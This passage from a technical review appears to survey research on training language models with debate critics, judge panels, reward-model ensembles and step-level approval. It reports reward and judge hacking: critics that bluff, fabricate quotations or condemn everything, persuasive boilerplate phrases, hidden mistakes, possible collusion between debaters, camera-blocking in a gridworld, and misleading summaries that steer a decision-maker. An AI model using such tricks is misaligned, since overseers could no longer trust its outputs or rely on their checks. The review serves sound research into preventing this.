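Another finding is worrying for long tasks. When trained with the answer key, the model earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones, but this gap was far smaller when it was trained with the judge. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the gap widened a lot with the answer key and only a little with the judge.

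This is less encouraging for training with a judge than it sounds, because part of what carries over so well is the ability to persuade the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. For example, a sentence written as if it came from the judge works as well in geometry as in algebra. Training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could therefore make a model's answers to many others worse.

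Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimization will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. They think a critic that learns alongside the proposer can prevent it, because the critic can respond to new tricks while the judge stays the same.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

A critic that learns can also exploit the judge's weaknesses. In preliminary runs with no length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Accuracy then collapsed. The critic also has the advantage of moving second, so it can fit its attack to the proposer's solution, whereas the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack.

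Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised them more the further they exceeded the limit. The three limits gave similar accuracy, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and sometimes dominated. They think judge hacking is "probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players in a similar way.

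The limit applies only to the text the judge sees. The critic can still search for a flaw at length in its private reasoning, but it has to explain it in a paragraph. That is enough to point out a failing input or a wrong sign. A subtle error may need more explanation, and the judge could then accept a bad solution because of the limit.

Instructions did little to keep the critic honest. The default prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By late training it rarely conceded, because it earned reward only when the judge voted against the proposer. A different prompt, which told it never to call a solution correct, led to the same behaviour. The critic's freedom to agree was an advantage in the fixed-answer experiments by Elasky and colleagues, but that advantage would probably disappear under training with this reward.

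Much of what the critic learned was nitpicking. It asked, for instance, whether the numbers in a problem were real or complex, which won it an occasional vote but rarely a majority. In another case, it claimed that a correct solution about geometric sequences contradicted itself, but the judge rechecked the steps and dismissed the objection. The normal judge could usually cope with bluffs of this length.

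### When the judge rejects nearly everything

In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, the critic overpowered the judge, but the proposer still improved. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model played both proposer and critic on an easier collection of mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose more than with the judge alone but less than with the answer key.

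Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct work. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to say at first that the solution looked right, then denounce it in the debate's last message, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge also came to reject more correct work, but more slowly.

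These results come from a single random seed. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which made room for improvement but made the setting less realistic.

It may seem odd that a proposer can improve when the judge rejects most of its good work. The reason is that training of this kind compares several solutions to the same problem and reinforces those that score above their average. With $p$, $a$ and $b$ as in the formula for the MCC, the average reward is $pa+(1-p)b$, so a correct solution beats the average by

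$$a-\big(pa+(1-p)b\big)=(1-p)(a-b)$$

Only the difference between $a$ and $b$ matters. Suppose that 75% of solutions are correct, and compare a lenient judge with a harsh one:

| Judge | Approves correct | Approves wrong | Accuracy | MCC | Correct solution's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 85% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.025 |
| Harsh | 20% | 5% | 39% | 0.18 | 0.038 |

The harsh judge is wrong most of the time but gives the proposer a stronger incentive to answer correctly. This advantage disappears if the critic wins every debate, because $a$ and $b$ are then both close to zero. This may have happened in the runs without a word limit, where accuracy collapsed.

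A step-level approver could tolerate some unfair criticism for the same reason, as long as its scores are only used to rank alternative actions. But some approvers also decide whether an action can go ahead. An approver that had learned to reject four out of five good actions would be useless for this, even if it had trained the agent well.

### Weaker judges and dishonest players

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. They turned off its private reasoning and made it answer in fewer than fifty words. The proposer gamed this judge faster, and adding a critic helped less than it had with the normal judge. Adding a rebuttal, in which the proposer answers the critic, helped further and made the proposer nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a critic alone. A rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge.

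The critic invented quotations from the solution or accused the proposer of misreading the problem, often in capitals, and it easily swayed the judge when the proposer could not reply. When the proposer could reply, it also used capitals and accused the critic of misrepresenting it. But the judge then paid more attention to the mathematics, perhaps because it had two conflicting accounts to compare. The researchers call this a tentative point in favour of longer debates, though they say they had hoped the debaters would behave better.

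In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first it obeyed, sometimes clumsily, as when it wrote in one solution that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. During training it stopped following the instruction, with or without a critic, and accuracy recovered to roughly its usual peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than constructing a convincing error. With the normal judge, debate kept its advantage over the judge alone. With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to mislead. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training and made the judge worse, but the proposer became about as accurate as it did without such instructions.

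An instruction in a prompt is a mild test, because the reward works against it on every problem. Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying the behaviour that training would reinforce. They made the bad behaviour rarer and found that it lasted longer. In their first experiment, they fine-tuned a small critic to accept false claims about health but still challenge false claims on other subjects. They then trained it to catch a model that lied half the time. A simulated judge penalised the critic for accepting false health claims, but did so only some of the time when the judge was weak.

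After the fine-tuning, the critic caught 8% of the health lies. Training with a judge that penalised every lapse raised this to about 74% after more than 6,000 steps, and the rate was still climbing. A critic without the bad habit had reached about 90% much earlier. The fine-tuned critic lagged further behind with weaker judges, even though challenging lies was always the better policy. Two language models did slightly worse as judges than simulated judges that caught the same share of lapses. Brown and colleagues suggest that a real judge keeps missing the same cases, so on some questions the critic is never penalised for staying silent.

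The second experiment trained both sides of a debate. The model started out giving wrong answers on every subject and was instructed to keep doing so on health questions, which made up about 14% of the training data. It soon recovered on other subjects but much more slowly on health, where longer debates slowed it further. This happened because the improvement on other subjects had stopped carrying over to health. The debaters hadn't fooled the judges, who usually noticed and penalised the bad answers. Once health questions made up half the data, health and the other subjects recovered at the same rate.

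This makes Kenton and colleagues' result less reassuring than it looks. Their training overrode the instruction to mislead, but that instruction applied to every problem. Training will rarely correct an agent that misbehaves only on an unusual kind of action, and the agent's good behaviour on other actions may not generalise to that kind.

### Critiques that somebody checks

Word limits make it harder for a critic to bully the judge. A more direct remedy is to pay the critic only for flaws that exist. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, do this with a method called reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic. Their starting point is that a good output has to meet many requirements at once. A biography must get every fact right, and a program must handle every input. Nobody can check all the inputs, so the critic picks the requirement that the output is most likely to fail, and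 an outside checker, or validator, tests only that one. In symbols, training looks for

$$\pi_g=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi_c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,c)\big]$$

The proposer $\pi$ writes an output $a$ for the task $s$, the critic $\pi_c$ names a requirement $c$, and $R$ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if it doesn't. For a biography, the critic names a doubtful fact and the validator checks it against Wikipedia. The critic wins if the fact is wrong, and otherwise the proposer wins, however forceful the criticism was. A critic that condemned everything, like the one in the Qwen experiment, would lose most of the time once the proposer became good.

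The share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but needed 439,000 checks instead of 77,000. Training against a fixed reward model reached only 72.3%. The gain was much smaller on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, where the score rose from 91.5% to 93.3%, while training against a reward model lowered it to 89.0%.

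All of this depends on the validator's accuracy. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the biographies became slightly less accurate than they had been before training. A good validator is easy to build for the hard-coded sorting program. The critic proposes the list 3, 1, 4, and the validator runs the program on it and compares the output with the sorted list. But if the critic objects that an agent should have checked the stock before contacting a supplier, no lookup or test can show whether the objection is right, so the approver has to weigh arguments again.

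### Does the critic have to learn?

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues call training essential because a frozen critic did no better than no critic in their preliminary runs. They give no figures for those runs, and they accessed the frozen critics through an external API, so the result might also be because those models were less suited to the task.

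The numbers in *RLAC* are more informative. Wu and colleagues compared a frozen critic with one that learned, using a smaller Qwen model and eight-sentence biographies:

| | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

With the trained critic, the proposer learned to write biographies with more correct facts and fewer wrong ones. The frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts, but this was partly because the proposer wrote less, and its biographies contained fewer correct facts than before training.

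On code, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the proposer learned to avoid the kinds of bug that critic looked for. The trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The effect on the final programs was tiny, with HumanEval scores of 92.1% and 93.3%, a difference of about two problems out of 164.

In earlier best-of-n experiments, choosing harsher critiques made no detectable difference to accuracy. This is largely compatible with the result in *RLAC*, where the frozen critic lost its value only as the proposer adapted to it, since the proposer in the best-of-n experiments never changed. Those experiments can show that an ordinary critic is good enough for the proposer's current answers, but not how long it will remain so once the proposer is trained against it.

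Training a critic on the judge's verdicts teaches it both to find flaws and to win arguments. Kenton and colleagues partly separated these skills by training only the critic, with the answer key, against solutions from a fixed model. When they rewarded the critic for saying whether a solution was right, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. So the model could spot wrong solutions, but the judge couldn't make full use of that ability. Under the normal debate reward, the critic may have found bluffing easier to learn than explaining.

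A developer could periodically put the latest version of the proposer in the critic's role without rewarding it for winning. This critic would have the proposer's current abilities but no practice at pressuring this judge. It is unclear whether it would find the proposer's new tricks. Where validators exist, rewarding the critic for flaws they confirm seems clearly better.

### Prover-estimator debate in training

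Prover-estimator debate, in which the estimator gives probabilities for the prover's subclaims, has stronger theoretical guarantees than a single critique. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play this game, but the training had very little effect.

The researchers used Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about long stories. Larger commercial models labelled each subclaim true or false. After each round of debates, the researchers trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, which is the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one). Every fifth round, they trained the prover with reinforcement learning.

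The estimator's score fluctuated without clearly improving, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate, it gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it had access to the story. An estimator that always outputs 50% scores 0.25 on every subclaim, true or false, and gives the judge no information. The prover's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support. The prover's reward stayed near or below zero, and its behaviour barely changed from the start of training.

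Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and they describe the failure as structural rather than a result of small models. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. The prover hardly changed, so the experiments didn't test how the incentives would affect a prover that learns. The debates were also shallow, the labels were noisy, and the largest model needed four days for 120 rounds of training. Guan and Hou didn't test a prover that deliberately hid a flaw, and they say their results don't refute the theory.

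The experiment is more useful as a list of prerequisites for training the prover. Guan and Hou recommend checking that the labels are stable, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, and only then training the prover. The same order would make sense for an approver that breaks an agent's action into subclaims, because if the approver's probabilities are mostly noise, the agent's reward will be too.

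The protocol with these guarantees hasn't yet trained successfully, and none of them apply to the debate that did train well, which consisted of one short critique and a verdict.

### From mathematics answers to agent actions

Competition mathematics differs from an agent's work in ways that could make the method work better or worse for agents. The judge in the main experiment could solve most of the problems itself, and each problem had a fixed numerical answer. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasion to be harder to tell from sound reasoning when there is no such answer to check against. For example, an approver predicting whether an email to a supplier will help can't check the prediction by calculation.

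In another respect, the mathematics task may be harder than judging an action. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and flawed reasoning can still lead to the right answer, so after finding a flaw the judge had to work out the answer itself. An approver can mark an action down once the critic has shown that it would delete the wrong file. Judging only the final answer also meant that a proposer got full reward for reaching the right answer by faulty reasoning.

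Two of the methods that failed look relevant to agents. In one, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions at once and rewarded the one it preferred, hoping that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. The proposer gamed this judge faster than it gamed a judge that saw a single solution. This suggests that having an approver choose between two candidate actions may be risky. However, no debaters argued about the solutions in this experiment, so it provides little evidence about Shah's version, in which they would.

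When they also made the proposer write its solution as short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. This doesn't directly test step-level approval, because the judge still gave a single verdict on the whole solution, whereas MONA scores each step separately. The researchers think the format took up effort that the model needed for the mathematics. An agent that has to cut its work into pieces small enough to approve could perform worse for the same reason.

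Longer tasks would also give the agent more chances to exploit the approver. In a fifty-step task, the same approver scores the agent fifty times, and hacks that work on one problem tend to work on others. An agent could learn a persuasive phrase while editing a file and use it later when sending a message. MONA removes the incentive to plan such a sequence, but it doesn't stop the agent from reusing a successful phrase at other steps.

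A word limit that suits mathematics may be too tight for large actions. A hundred words are plenty for a critic to tell an approver that a compiler is really a lookup table and name a program missing from it, but may not be enough to explain why the features of a database don't work together. A developer could raise the limit for larger steps, but that would give the critic more room to bluff on the actions that the approver finds hardest to check.

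The debaters might also collude, and the critic helps only if it tries to win. Kenton and colleagues expect that two copies of an already misaligned model could easily cooperate to fool the judge. They suggest starting debate training before the models have any such aim, so that competition discourages cooperation from then on.

To study tasks without an answer key, they suggest training a small model with a small judge and measuring quality with a much stronger judge that the model never trains against. This would make it possible to test debate on an agent's actions without human labels. But if both judges come from the same family, they may share weaknesses. A phrase that fools the small judge might then fool the strong one too, and the hack would look like an improvement.

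## Optimizing against ensembles of reward models and judges

Since 2023, researchers have trained policies and selected outputs against several approvers at once, at first small reward models and more recently panels of language models.

### Five reward models trained on the same data

The first result, from Coste and colleagues, was encouraging. They used Gao and colleagues' synthetic setup, in which a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model replaces human raters. The gold model chose between pairs of answers to everyday instructions. The researchers flipped a quarter of its choices at random, to imitate disagreement among human raters, and trained five smaller reward models on the resulting data. The five models differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the layer that outputs the score.

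A language model then wrote up to 12,500 answers to each instruction, and the researchers kept the answer that the ensemble scored highest. With the noisy labels, selecting by the mean of the five scores eventually lowered the gold score. Selecting by the minimum or by the mean minus half the variance did not. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than those of a typical single reward model.

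Over-optimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance among its scores reduced over-optimization, but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. This combination didn't reduce final quality. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimization took a penalty twenty times as large, which also limited real improvement.

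Two features of the setup probably inflated the ensemble's results. Randomly flipped labels don't train a consistent bias into reward models, but human preferences can. The gold model also defined quality, so if it overrated long answers, for example, a policy that learned to write longer ones would have appeared to improve.

### Why different pretraining helps

*Helping or Herding?*, by researchers at Google, used human preferences instead. A reward model usually starts as a language model that has learned from a large body of general text (pretraining), and then learns from a much smaller set of preferences (fine-tuning). The researchers pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news without factual errors.

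On familiar data, the resulting reward models were about equally accurate. The largest ones matched human choices between Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining picked the best of the same 16 outputs, their choices differed more than half the time. A model's top choices also got much lower scores from models with different pretraining than from models with the same pretraining.

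The likely reason is that pretraining largely determines which features of a text a model represents, and fine-tuning then attaches scores to those features. Five fine-tuned copies of one model start from the same features, so they tend to score unfamiliar text in similar ways. Separate pretraining runs use different samples of text and start from different random values, so their features can differ more.

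In best-of-n selection on the Reddit task, the summaries chosen by a typical single reward model beat those of the unoptimized policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble averaging five models with different fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and one averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%, more than double the gain.

In the reinforcement learning experiments, a larger reward model graded the policy's outputs. Its scores often fell during training when the policy was optimized against a single reward model or an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning. When the members had different pretraining, scores fell only for ensembles of the smallest models. However, the grader had learned from the same preferences as the ensembles. PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't seen those preferences, detected more reward hacking.

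The researchers found that taking the mean was the best or nearly the best way to combine scores, and that taking the minimum was generally worse. Afrin and Shihab also found no rule clearly better than the mean. In their experiment, a very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and about 44 of the problems had at least one right answer. Selecting answers by the mean score of five judges gave a right answer for 12 problems, compared with 13 for the minimum score and 9 for the best single judge. The ensemble's scores were less inflated than a single judge's, but it still failed to pick a right answer for most of the problems that had one.

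### Hacks that every member rewarded

*Helping or Herding?* also describes habits that policies learned even when the ensemble's members had different pretraining:

- The assistant began to write lists. The share of its answers in list form rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the original post.
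- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary can't get a number wrong if it contains none.

These problems were hard to predict from the preference data. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries, and training greatly amplified this preference. Lists were equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so a developer who checked the data for a bias towards lists would have found none.

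Penalizing disagreement does not remove a bias that all the members of an ensemble share, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that enlarging the ensemble does not remove it either. The researchers at Google point to earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it for examples far from their training data. Optimization moves the policy's outputs towards such examples, where all the members may wrongly extrapolate the same trend.

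### A crowd of language models

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested whether a more varied group would do better. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics without an answer key. An evaluator read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

At first, the model being trained evaluated its own solutions. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained with the answer key. When the researchers trained it for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic, repeated their final answers and contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

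The researchers then added three frozen evaluators from other developers (Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo) and averaged the four logarithms. The reward became smoother during training, but accuracy collapsed near the end as before. Most of the evaluators gave high scores to the same empty templates.

Averaging logarithms is already a fairly pessimistic rule. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the mean probability is 0.68, but the mean logarithm is the same as if all four had given 0.29. One very low probability would therefore have lowered the reward a lot, so the collapse suggests that no evaluator gave very low probabilities for long. The test was not very demanding for the policy, though, because all four evaluators were small and one was the model in training.

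Showing one evaluator the correct answer in a small share of its prompts worked much better than adding three evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers did this in 10% of prompts and declined only slightly when they did it in 1%. An evaluator that can see the right answer is much harder to persuade that a wrong one is correct.

### Does a cautious starting policy help?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that trying to protect an ensemble by starting with a policy that stays close to familiar behaviour can backfire. They first trained three versions of a Qwen policy on a fixed set of preferences, with weak, medium or strong pressure to stay near the original model. They then trained each version on mathematics problems, using the mean score of three smaller Qwen reward models as the reward.

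To measure the damage, they subtracted relative growth in accuracy from relative growth in the ensemble's score and summed the positive differences over training. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, and the most conservative policy had the highest, which was the worst result.

This is very weak evidence, since there were only three settings and the difference was negative for most of training. In one run it reached about minus three million, which suggests that the researchers divided by a starting score close to zero. The second round of training also penalized the more conservative policies more strongly for moving away from their starting points, so two things changed at once.

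The measurements also conflict with Sahoo and colleagues' explanation that conservative training narrows the range of a policy's outputs and moves them away from the reward models' training data. The variety of outputs was nearly the same in all three policies, and the most conservative policy's outputs were closest to that data. In their appendix, they derive the opposite relationship between conservatism and variety from the one they set out to prove. The reward models did disagree more about the conservative policies, but the reward was the plain mean of their scores, so the experiment doesn't show what a penalty for disagreement would have done.

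### Cheaper substitutes

Scoring every action with five reward models takes about five times as much compute as scoring it with one. WARM needs less because it averages the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models into a single model. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) combines this idea with a mixture of experts, a network in which different inputs activate different sub-networks.

This method copies parts of one language model to make eight experts. One expert is always active, and a router chooses among the other seven. After training on preferences, the method merges all eight into one reward model that takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

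They tested the method on a 1.1-billion-parameter model and used a larger reward model as the grader. Policies trained against the merged model generally scored higher than policies trained against WARM or a four-model ensemble that used the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty. This was true whether four or six of the routed experts were active during training. Scores still fell after peaking, so merging reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it.

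All of these reward models were weak. The best merged version agreed with human choices only 58% to 61% of the time on three preference tests, where guessing would score 50%. The grader had also learned from the same preference data, so it may have shared some of their mistakes. Merging has another drawback for approval training, since a merged model gives only one score and the developer can't see when its parts would have disagreed.

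A developer could instead use the compute for one better judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies learned to get very high rewards from small judges while their scores from a much larger independent judge fell. When the small judge reasoned before scoring, quality peaked higher and then fell less severely.

### How often judges make the same errors

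Using approvers from different developers may not prevent shared mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both answer a question wrongly choose the same wrong answer, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, which covered 71 models, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. In the other, which covered 349 models and had more options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

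Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. This affects approval because a judge tends to mark a mistake as correct if it would have made the same one. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

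*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports similar results for nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Each of the three pairs with the most correlated errors combined models from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

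Newer and stronger judges have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compares several panels on 400 pairs of responses, where the judge has to choose the better one:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
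| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six commercial models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three developers, yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so a second strong judge catches few of the first one's errors. These three are still much better approvers than the open models. Based on the averages in the table, two of them would both be wrong on about 5% of the pairs, compared with about 16% for two open models.

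Mixing strong and weak judges produced the panel with the most independent errors. But on these pairs the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three strongest judges, because the weaker models added many errors. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%).

Even a very different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that the errors of language models also correlate with those of decision models, a separate class of automated judge. The language models made nearly all the confident errors that one decision model made.

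For a minimum rule, the most important figure is how often every approver fails at once, which average correlation doesn't measure. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows that this rate can't be calculated from correlations between pairs and that it varies by subject. On a set of mathematics problems, 17 models were all wrong 5.2% of the time. On 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right. A developer would have to measure the rate on the agent's own kind of work.

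### Whether a hack carries over to other judges

These measurements use ordinary answers rather than the unusual ones a policy finds during training. It is more informative to train a policy against one judge and then test its successful hacks on another.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a Gemma model on mathematics with a copy of itself as the judge. In three of five runs, the judge's approval rose but accuracy did not. By the end of those runs, the judge accepted 75% to 82% of wrong answers, up from 54%. A Qwen judge that was not used in training also accepted more wrong answers from two of these runs, with its rate rising from 35% to over 60%. An ensemble of these two judges would therefore have given limited protection.

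*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports a more mixed result. Hacks that worked on the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled a Llama judge, but hacks that worked on larger Qwen judges sometimes did. The reason may be that a weak judge has crude flaws that other judges don't share, while a policy has to learn to write more generally persuasive text to fool a stronger judge. If so, better approvers would be harder to fool, but the hacks that did succeed would be more likely to pass the whole panel.

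A developer could run the same test before a long training run. If most hacks against the first approver also get high scores from the second, adding the second will mainly increase the cost.

### Which differences matter

Changing the random seed or the wording of the instructions makes approvers only slightly more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a second judge that differed from the first only in training seed was worth about a tenth of an independent judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, rewording the prompt changed almost nothing, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Different pretraining helps more, but the Google experiments and the crowd of evaluators show its limits.

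Differences in information look more promising. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiments, the rare prompts with correct answers stabilized training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* also attributes its hacks to what the judge is conditioned on rather than to having too few judges. None of these experiments gave approvers different roles, such as asking one to score the action and another to look for ways it might mislead. Rewording a question is a much smaller change than asking a different one, so the negative results from varying prompts don't show whether different roles would help.

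An ensemble should catch an action that exploits a quirk of one member. *Helping or Herding?* includes an off-topic reply that one reward model scored highly but the ensemble gave a lower score. An ensemble should also catch errors that come from random noise in the training labels, because separate models are less likely to learn them in the same way.

Whether an ensemble catches the hard-coded sorting program depends on what its members see. At least one of five approvers will probably reject the program if they read its code, but all five will approve it if they see only a report that every test passed. Replacing one of those five with an approver that runs the program on a new list would improve the chance of catching it more than adding five others that read the same report.

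Polished explanations and confident claims of success are likely to pass, since many models reward them. Omissions, like the numbers missing from the news summaries, are also likely to pass. An agent that proposes to contact a supplier could leave out that nobody has checked the stock. Approvers from five developers might all rate the message as clear and helpful, while a single approver with access to the stock records could see that the order was unnecessary.

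## Experiments that score every step or action

A full test of an assisted approver would train an agent on a long task with immediate approval as its only reward. The approver would have help from a critic, a debate or a panel of models, and the test would count the misleading actions it still approved. No published experiment appears to have combined this kind of training, known as myopic approval, with any of these aids. Some researchers have weakened the approver in MONA without giving it any help. Others have trained models on step-by-step scores, usually letting later scores reinforce earlier steps. Others have had a critic review each of an agent's actions and then measured whether the agent finished its task.

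### MONA with a noisy approver

Farquhar and colleagues studied tasks longer than two steps using Camera Dropbox, a toy world on a small grid. The agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points per step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can score with both boxes, so an agent with ordinary training learns to block the camera.

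To get exact approval, the researchers took a policy that does the task as intended and calculated its expected reward from each situation. With this approval, the MONA agent pushes in one box and leaves the camera alone. They then added random noise to the approval and varied how far ahead the agent optimized. Plain MONA optimizes one step at a time, but an agent can also optimize the rewards of the next few steps and rely on approval only for later steps.

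A longer horizon made hacking more likely, because more of the payoff from blocking the camera fell within it. But when the approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Farquhar and colleagues could pick a horizon that avoided hacking even when the approval was very noisy, because they knew what the hack looked like. A developer who didn't know the hack would see only that a longer horizon made up for a poor approver, and might extend it too far.

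Random noise is also a fairly harmless kind of error, because it doesn't tend to favour the hack. The approval in Camera Dropbox depends on the true positions of the boxes, so blocking the camera corrupts the reward but not the approval. Because the agent can't mislead this approver, the experiment can't test approval gaming.

Farquhar and colleagues count their two language-model experiments as further evidence that incomplete approval can still work. The test grader ignored coverage, and the loan monitor checked only for mentions of nationality. But in one loan experiment, the researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality raised the score. The ordinary agent still didn't mention nationality and conveyed it through the tone of its summaries, as before. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.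 If so, the monitor's score had little effect on the agent, and the experiment can't show how well a poor approver guides training.

The loan agent also learned to steer a frozen decision-maker when its approval depended on that model's results. Farquhar and colleagues also tested the ordinary agent with a frozen decision-maker, and the results suggest that such steering takes little practice. The agent's first hack needed little coordination between the summary and the decision, and it found a better hack, which depended on both, only later in training. The early hack was in effect a single misleading summary, and it might have swayed a human approver too.

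### Learned approvers in Camera Dropbox

Real approvers have to learn what to approve, and Heath tried to reproduce this in Camera Dropbox. Two simple classifiers looked at the agent's situation, its move and the time step. One estimated the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking. The approval was the difference between them:

$$r^{A}=P(\text{intended})-P(\text{hacked})$$

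| Training | Hacked | Did the task as intended | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with the best learned approver | 0% | 11.9% | about 88% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, and Heath did not repeat those runs. The third row is one new run with an approver that learned from 512 examples.

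The absence of hacking in that run is very weak evidence of safety, because the agent had barely learned to do anything. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, or roughly thirty full-length episodes of 50 steps, compared with about a million steps in the original experiments. Its average return was −0.363, not much better than the −0.5 it would get by wandering for 50 steps without scoring.

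A fair comparison would use an ordinary agent trained just as briefly, which might not have learned to block the camera either. The 91.5% in the table comes from runs about 650 times as long. Heath also suggests that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent any coherent behaviour, good or bad. With longer training, the agent might learn the task or start hacking, and the short run doesn't show which.

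The learned approver also had an advantage that MONA isn't supposed to need, because one of its classifiers had learned to recognize hacking from examples. The approver could therefore give lower scores to moves that led to hacking. The difficult case for MONA is a hack nobody has thought of, and there would be no examples of that.

Heath's code includes other approvers, including a noisy one and one with deliberately wrong values, so other researchers could run the full comparison at the original length. The test-driven coding task would be better than a gridworld for testing critics or ensembles, because it already contains a hack that fits in one action, which is writing a program that stores the expected test outputs. A researcher could remove the length penalty, train one MONA agent with an unaided approver and another whose approver reads a critique, and compare their programs on held-out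 tests.

### Why models learn to plan without solving

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and not only the final answer. The steps are usually short passages of reasoning about a mathematics problem. These models are good at picking the best of several finished solutions but have a poor record as a training reward. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame much of this on the way that ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards. If $r_i$ is the score of step $i$, training reinforces step $t$ in proportion to

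$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

They propose using the lowest score from step $t$ onward instead. If step $w$ has the lowest score in the whole solution, then

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w\end{cases}$$

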